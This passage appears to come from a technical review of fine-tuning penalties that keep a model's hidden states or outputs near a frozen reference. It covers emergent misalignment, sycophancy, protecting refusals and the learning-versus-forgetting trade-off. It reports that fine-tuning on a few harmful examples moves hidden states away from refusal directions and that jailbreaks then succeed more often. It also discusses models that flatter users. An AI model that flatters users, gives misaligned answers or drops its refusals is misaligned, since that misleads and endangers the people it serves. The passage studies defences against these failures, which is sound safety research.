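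A KL penalty on harmful data has less of this problem at the start of an answer. The reference model tends to give good advice, so it assigns the first harmful words a low probability, and the KL rises when the trained model makes them likely. Once an answer is clearly harmful, the reference model may assign a high probability to further harmful text, which would make the KL penalty less informative too.

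Real hidden states probably don't change as neatly as in this example. If fine-tuning instead added 2 to the value on all text, the squared distance would be 4 on both harmful and aligned examples. A direct test would keep the model, layers and λ the same across training runs and change only the text used to compute the penalty.

### How far the protection reaches

Aligned examples seem to protect behaviour mainly on related subjects, as the capital-city examples did in the sycophancy experiment. Azarbal and colleagues studied this limit with a simpler task.

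In one experiment, a Gemma model learned to name a colour from a point's position and a trigger word. The trigger words came from seven categories, including animals, foods and positive emotions, and the model reached 100% accuracy. The model was then fine-tuned to swap the colours only when the trigger word was a positive emotion, and its accuracy on all the other categories fell to zero.

Adding examples with one trigger word from another category mostly restored the right answer for that word alone. With five words from the same category, the improvement spread to categories that weren't in the training data. Random strings, which are the least like positive emotions, recovered first. Negative emotions recovered slowly, and adding examples of them rarely helped the other categories.

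This experiment added the extra examples to the training data and didn't use a penalty, so it's only indirect evidence about hidden states. But it suggests that behaviour is hardest to protect on subjects close to the one being trained. If so, a developer who fine-tunes a model on financial tasks would need aligned examples about finance, not just general polite answers.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument, similar to the one in *CFA*. Training can change a layer's weights a lot even when a penalty keeps the layer's output nearly unchanged on a chosen set of texts, and the output can then change a lot on other inputs.

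They conclude that activation penalties are not enough without some limit on the weights. How often such penalties fall short in fine-tuning is an empirical question, and their own experiments suggest that an activation penalty alone can be quite effective.

### Protecting refusals

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have replicated the LDIFS test on emergent misalignment. But several newer supervised experiments show that losses on hidden states can affect safety behaviour, usually when they target particular features or prompts.

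Peng and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to refusals. Before fine-tuning, they recorded these features' activations on a set of harmful prompts. During training, they ran the current model on harmful prompts as well as on the task data, and penalised the mean squared difference between the features' current activations and the recorded values. They also restricted weight updates to directions that have little effect on how the model processes harmful prompts.

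They fine-tuned four models on sentiment, news and mathematics tasks, then measured the share of unsafe responses to harmful prompts that the training hadn't included:

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0% | 9.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5% | 24.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.2% | 10.1% |

Average accuracy on the new tasks was about the same as with plain fine-tuning. The feature penalty alone protected refusals better than the strongest earlier defence in the comparison, and using both restrictions together worked best.

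This is the clearest evidence that an activation penalty can protect alignment in a language model, but it comes from a favourable case. Both the penalty and the test used explicit harmful requests, so coverage was much less of a problem than it would be for a failure that developers hadn't foreseen. The researchers note that subtler safety violations and more advanced jailbreaks need further study. The weight restriction also relies on a sample of harmful prompts, so it doesn't guarantee protection on every unseen input.

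*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) protected refusals without running the penalty on harmful prompts. The paper first showed that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on only ten harmful examples moved its hidden states away from the directions associated with refusing, and that attacks succeeded more often as this happened.

One method keeps the model's weights frozen and learns small edits to its hidden states. It penalises only the part of each edit that lies along the refusal directions, using the ordinary task data. In tests on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, attacks succeeded about as often against the edited models as against the originals, and the edited models performed competitively on the new tasks.

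The design probably explains why task data was enough. Every edit at a given layer lies within the same small set of directions, whatever the input. If training turns those directions away from the refusal directions, the edits at that layer don't interfere with refusals on harmful requests either. Ordinary fine-tuning is less predictable because a changed hidden state passes through many later layers whose weights are also changing.

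*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trained a model so that its whole hidden-state vectors on an altered prompt, such as one with a jailbreak added, matched those on the clean version. This made jailbreaks less effective. In a related test without training, replacing the hidden states on altered prompts with those from clean prompts reduced sycophancy more when done at all layers than at one.

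Matching every token made the model's behaviour diverge, so the loss was applied only to the text that both prompts shared at the end. The target was the model's response to a better prompt rather than its earlier hidden state on the same prompt. The experiment shows that a whole-vector loss can change alignment-related behaviour, but it doesn't test the effect of keeping a model close to a frozen copy.

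### When the reference model has faults

All of these penalties preserve what the reference model does, good or bad. A squared distance penalises a move away from flattery as much as an equal move away from honesty. If the reference model tends to flatter users and reinforcement learning would have reduced this, the penalty works against the improvement.

Kaczér and colleagues assume that the reference model is aligned. This was reasonable in their experiments, because the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than one in a thousand of the general questions. The same is true of Azarbal and colleagues' medical experiment. But because the reference models had almost none of the faults being measured, these tests could hardly show what the penalty does when the reference model is misaligned.

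Other results suggest that the problem is real. In the supervised runs by Elcock and colleagues, the KL penalty prevented some improvements as well as the damage. Jailbreaks succeeded more often when Yin and colleagues held safety features at the level of a model that probably had little safety training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* raises a similar objection to methods that use a model's own outputs or hidden states as the training target.

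*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) measured how faithfully the KL penalty preserves a reference model's preferences, using networks trained on artificial tasks. The researchers compared the log-odds of equally rewarded answers before and after training. A slope of 1 means the trained network copied the reference exactly. With a KL coefficient of at least 0.04, the slopes were between 0.93 and 1.02.

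The networks therefore kept the reference model's relative preferences almost unchanged, as the formula for the best policy predicts. This preserves bad preferences, such as a preference for flattery, along with good ones, such as a preference for honesty.

After supervised fine-tuning in the same study, a simple readout could still recover the relevant information from the network at 98% of the original level, but the network's decisions had nearly stopped depending on that information. The measure of dependence was 0.15, compared with 1.00 for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the same reward.

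A hidden-state penalty at a middle layer could preserve the features for recognising a harmful request while fine-tuning stops later layers from using them. It could also preserve the features behind a fault without preserving the faulty behaviour.

Developers can reduce the problem by computing the penalty only on examples that the reference model handles well, as Azarbal and colleagues tried to do. Training is then freer to correct mistakes elsewhere. The penalty can still impede those corrections, because the same features may contribute to good and bad answers. Developers can also use a one-sided penalty like BLOCK-EM's, which leaves chosen features free to move in the safer direction.

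The timing of the frozen copy also matters. If a model learns much of its safety behaviour during reinforcement learning, a copy saved beforehand lacks that behaviour, and a strong penalty would make it harder to learn. It would then make more sense to finish the safety training first, save a new copy, and use it as the reference for later training on mathematics or code.

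## How much the penalty slows learning

A hidden-state penalty can slow training, so the model needs more steps to reach a given score. It can also change where training converges, so that the model never reaches that score, however long it trains.

### One number and one penalty

Suppose a hidden state is a single number h, which is 0 in the reference model, and the task is best solved at h = 1. The task loss is ½(h − 1)² and the penalty is λh². The total loss is lowest where its slope, (h − 1) + 2λh, is zero, so training settles at

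h = 1 ÷ (1 + 2λ)

| λ | End point | Share of the task improvement kept | Squared distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 97% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 56% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 9% | 0.002 |

A weak penalty keeps the model much closer to the frozen one with little loss in learning. At λ = 0.1, the squared distance falls by 31% and the model loses only 3% of the improvement, because the task loss is nearly flat around its minimum. For small λ, the loss in learning grows in proportion to λ², while the reduction in distance grows in proportion to λ. As λ rises, the model therefore loses more of the improvement for each unit of reduction in distance.

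The penalty doesn't slow the approach to the end point. With a learning rate of η, each step of gradient descent closes a fraction η(1 + 2λ) of the remaining gap, so a larger λ gets the model to its nearer end point sooner. A lower learning rate has the opposite effect. The table shows h during training with η = 0.01:

| Steps | No penalty | No penalty, half the learning rate | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
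| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.33 |

The effects of the penalty and the lower learning rate look similar after 100 steps and can be told apart only in the longer run. Developers who see a penalised model lagging should therefore train it for longer before concluding that the penalty limits how much it can learn.

*Forgetting in Language Models* found that lower learning rates reduced forgetting during supervised fine-tuning, but that halving a small learning rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same task loss. Replaying earlier data with a KL penalty allowed a high learning rate without the extra forgetting. A penalty can therefore shorten training if it replaces a very low learning rate.

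*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that, under a penalty on the weights, the distance from the original weights levelled off, at a smaller value when the penalty strength λ was larger. Acting alone, the penalty needs about 1/(ηλ) steps to bring the weights back, where η is the learning rate. With η at 0.0001 and λ at 0.1, that is 100,000 steps, so the penalty would have little effect in a run of 1,000 steps.

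Updating the reference model during training removes the penalty's limit on learning. With λ = 1, the single number settles at 0.33. If developers then save a new reference there and continue training, it settles at 0.56, then at 0.70, and after ten rounds it is above 0.98. Training therefore approaches the same end point as it would without the penalty, but takes longer, and the penalty no longer limits total drift.

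*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) makes a similar trade-off by constraining outputs. Its reference model makes small corrections to the policy's answers, and the constraint loosens as the answers improve. On dialogue and programming tasks, policies trained this way received substantially higher rewards and stayed stable, even though they moved far from the reference model.

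### When another route is open

The limit disappears if the model can solve the task through something the penalty doesn't cover. A second number, u, could represent the contribution of layers after the last anchor. The task loss is then ½(h + u − 1)², and the penalty is still λh². With h = 0 and u = 1, both terms are zero for any λ.

Training reaches this solution more slowly with the penalty. With λ = 1 and η = 0.01, h + u reaches 0.71 after 100 steps, compared with 0.87 without the penalty. After 1,000 steps, both are above 0.99. In the penalised run, h rises to about 0.2 and then falls back towards zero as u makes up more of the sum.

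Real models can often learn without changing the penalised hidden states. Training can change the layers after a penalised middle layer, or the small output layer of a reward model. A language model with a penalised last layer and a frozen unembedding matrix has no comparable way to learn, so its slowdown should be closer to that in the example with one number.

Extra routes also allow a penalty to do better than stopping early. If the model has only one number, h, stopping at h = 0.33 gives exactly the same model as training to the end with λ = 1. If it has two, h and u, stopping early leaves both partly changed, whereas the penalty lets the model finish learning and returns h to its original value.

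Avoiding the penalty doesn't guarantee that old behaviour is preserved, since changing u can damage it as easily as changing h. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* shows how much the outcome can vary.

In that 2026 paper, four networks generalised poorly after plain fine-tuning, scoring between 0.10 and 0.23. The researchers fine-tuned them again with a penalty that kept the hidden states at layer 5 close to their original values but left layer 6 and the output layer free to change. Two networks improved to between 0.30 and 0.40, and the other two stayed near chance. Forgetting fell in only one of the four, where the error on an earlier task dropped from 435 to 183.

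### Harmless tasks in supervised fine-tuning

Kaczér and colleagues measured how much their penalties hinder learning on harmless tasks. One set of problems changes the meaning of arithmetic symbols. In the simplest altered version, + means multiply and × means add, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Two harder versions change all four symbols. In another task, the model answers questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and the answers are phrases from a passage in the prompt.

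The table gives the share of exactly correct answers after supervised fine-tuning, with λ at 1.0 for LDIFS and a coefficient of 0.1 for the KL penalty:

| Task | Before training | No penalty | LDIFS | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.8% | 37.0% | 36.0% | 48.2% |
| + and × swapped | 0% | 30.0% | 29.4% | 0% |
| All four symbols swapped in pairs | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.9% | 1.0% |
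| All four symbols changed in a cycle | 0% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 0% |
| Faroese questions | 0% | 41.6% | 39.5% | 44.6% |

LDIFS barely slowed learning, but at the same setting it also failed to reduce emergent misalignment. This result is not evidence that the penalty can reduce misalignment with little loss of learning, because a penalty too weak to have any effect would produce the same scores.

Each score comes from a single run. Kaczér and colleagues repeated plain training on the Faroese questions five times and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. LDIFS scored only about 1 point below that average. The KL penalty scored almost 4 points above it, a difference that is probably not due to chance.

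The KL penalty completely stopped the model from learning the altered arithmetic but helped with Faroese, although the model started at 0% accuracy on both. Starting accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the penalty slows learning. The effect of a KL penalty depends on how much probability the reference model assigns to the words of the right answer. For Faroese, the reference model may already assign a fair amount to phrases it can copy from a passage, even if it rarely produces the exact answer. In the altered arithmetic, the right answer to 4 + 2 is 8, which is very unlikely under the ordinary rules.

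Even so, a score of zero is surprising for a coefficient of 0.1. Suppose the reference model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.1%. If the task loss and the KL are both averaged over tokens, the total loss is lowest when the trained model gives that digit a probability of about 97%. With a coefficient of 1.0, that probability falls to about 18%, and an answer that needed several such digits would almost always be wrong. The score might be zero because the code averages the task loss over tokens but sums the KL, which would make the penalty much stronger at any given coefficient.

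It is unknown whether a hidden-state penalty strong enough to have an effect would also prevent the model from learning the altered arithmetic. That would probably depend on which layers were penalised.

### A benchmark from reinforcement learning

Kaczér and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 1,000 school mathematics problems. They varied the KL penalty but didn't test a hidden-state penalty, so the results are only a reference point for how much one might slow learning. The table gives averages over three runs, tested on 100 new problems. The highest possible reward was 9.5.

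| Training | Correct answers | Average reward | Share of the accuracy gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.3% | 6.49 | – |
| β = 0 | 90.7% | 8.95 | 100% |
| β = 0.1 | 87.7% | 8.46 | 88% |
| β = 0.3 | 78.3% | 7.57 | 49% |
| β = 1.0 | 61.3% | 6.04 | none |

The fall from 90.7% to 78.3% is consistent with the penalty making training converge closer to the frozen model, but slower learning could also explain it, because training made only one pass over the problems.

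The result at β = 1.0 needs another explanation, because the model ended up worse than it started. The best policy under a KL penalty earns at least as much average reward on the training problems as the reference model, since a copy of the reference model would earn the original reward with no penalty. A more likely cause is noise in GRPO's KL estimate, which a large β magnifies. A hidden-state loss term has less sampling noise, so it might avoid some of this damage, but nobody has tested that.

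These runs measured only mathematics performance and reward, so they don't show what the penalty preserved. For tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, the main alternative may be to use no penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers from 2025 that report better performance without KL regularisation. A hidden-state penalty would have to preserve something valuable to justify even a small loss of accuracy.

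### How ANCHOR's results changed with λ

Le and colleagues tested three strengths of ANCHOR, their last-layer penalty for reward models. The table shows how many percentage points the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 gained over its small teacher:

| λ | HelpSteer3 (training data) | Anthropic Helpful (unseen) | UltraFeedback (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.58 | 5.25 | 6.33 |
| 0.001 | 2.69 | 7.10 | 6.69 |
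| 0.0001 | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |

Results improved each time λ fell, down to 0.0001, the smallest nonzero value tested. Removing the penalty gave the worst results, so the best λ must be above zero. It could be below 0.0001, but these results can't show how much better a smaller value would be.

The penalty more clearly hurt Qwen models trained on UltraFeedback, though its weakest setting helped. Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful was 63.5% without a penalty, 60.6% with λ at 0.01, 63.0% at 0.001 and 65.2% at 0.0001.

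The strongest penalty kept the Llama model's hidden states closest to the original's, but the most accurate model had drifted further. Le and colleagues conclude that limited drift is useful. They chose λ by accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 data, which is reasonable for a reward model because its purpose is to judge answers well. Developers who want to protect refusals would need to measure those too, because the λ that gives the best task score may do very little to protect them.

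### Task accuracy with LDIFS in CLIP

Mukhoti and colleagues also chose λ by accuracy on the new task, and they acknowledge that this may not give the least forgetting. Their supervised experiments with CLIP are still the best evidence that a hidden-state penalty can preserve old abilities at little cost. The clearest case is the model they trained on German traffic signs:

| Training | Accuracy on traffic signs | Average change on other datasets |
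|---|---|---|
| New classifier on the original features | 86.7% | 0 |
| No penalty | 98.5% | −0.94 points |
| L2-SP | 95.0% | +1.18 points |
| LDIFS | 97.8% | +1.27 points |

LDIFS, which penalises feature distance, and L2-SP, which penalises changes to the weights, preserved other abilities about equally well. But LDIFS kept 94% of the gain on traffic signs, while L2-SP kept 70%. Penalising feature distance therefore worked better, at least at the penalty strengths compared.

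The difference was smaller on other tasks. Over all ten tasks, average accuracy on the new task was 91.6% without a penalty, 90.7% with L2-SP and 91.7% with LDIFS. LDIFS did better than L2-SP on nine of the ten.

Image classification is a favourable setting for a hidden-state penalty because each task gets its own new classifier, which the penalty doesn't constrain, and CLIP's original features already separate most of the classes. Reinforcement learning on a language model has neither advantage if the penalty applies to the last layer and the unembedding matrix is frozen.

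### Comparing whole curves

Comparing two penalties at the same coefficient can be misleading, because their formulas may differ only in scale. In the example with one number and λ = 0.1, training settles at 0.83 with a penalty of λh² and at 0.33 with one of 10λh². Either penalty can produce any result that the other can if λ is adjusted, even though the second seems to protect more and limit learning more at the same λ.

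A fair comparison tests each penalty at many strengths, from one that changes almost nothing to one that nearly stops learning. Plotting each run's gain on the new task against how well it preserves old behaviour gives a curve for each penalty. Developers can then see which penalty preserves more at the task score they need. If the curves cross, the better penalty depends on how much learning developers are willing to give up.

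*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests a method that mixes general text into the training data and penalises moving away from the original model. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, forgetting almost disappeared, but the model learned the new task slightly less well. With 0.001, it learned as well as in plain fine-tuning, and forgetting was still more than seven times lower. Testing only the larger coefficient would have suggested that reducing forgetting always impairs learning.

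The comparison between LDIFS and KL on altered arithmetic is limited because Kaczér and colleagues ran the KL penalty there only at 0.1. Weaker settings reduced learning much less in their misalignment experiments, so one of those might have allowed the model to learn the new symbols. The LDIFS results barely changed with λ, so they don't trace a trade-off curve.

ANCHOR's small lead over L2-SP also depends on λ, the penalty strength. On the two unseen datasets, L2-SP's average gain was about the same at all three of its strengths, and ANCHOR was clearly ahead only with λ at 0.0001. Testing more values near 0.0001 would show whether the lead is reliable.

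Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared the trade-off between reward and forgetting under several methods for a 3-billion-parameter language model. They trained the model repeatedly on whichever of its own answers a reward model scored highest, and tested its reading comprehension, common sense and translation before and after. They varied the settings of each method, including early stopping, LoRA, penalties on the weights and a penalty on output probabilities. All the methods reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward.

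Averaging the weights from before and after training gave a better curve than nearly all the others. The comparison didn't include a hidden-state penalty, but weight averaging is a strong baseline for one. It needs no reference model during training, and developers can try many mixtures after a single run.

Weight averaging also needs testing across a range of strengths. Le and colleagues' Llama reward model did better on unseen data when they kept 75% of the weight update, but when they kept only 50%, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell 17 points below the small teacher's.

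Training without the penalty should have its own curve, plotted from checkpoints saved at different steps. If a model trained with the penalty preserves no more than an unpenalised checkpoint with the same task score, developers could get the same benefit by stopping training early. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show whether a gap between the curves is larger than the usual variation between runs.

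When reinforcement learning uses a learned reward model, the reward is a poor measure of task gain, because a penalty that prevents over-optimisation would seem to slow learning. The task axis should therefore use a separate measure of quality, such as human judgements or a reward model not used in training.
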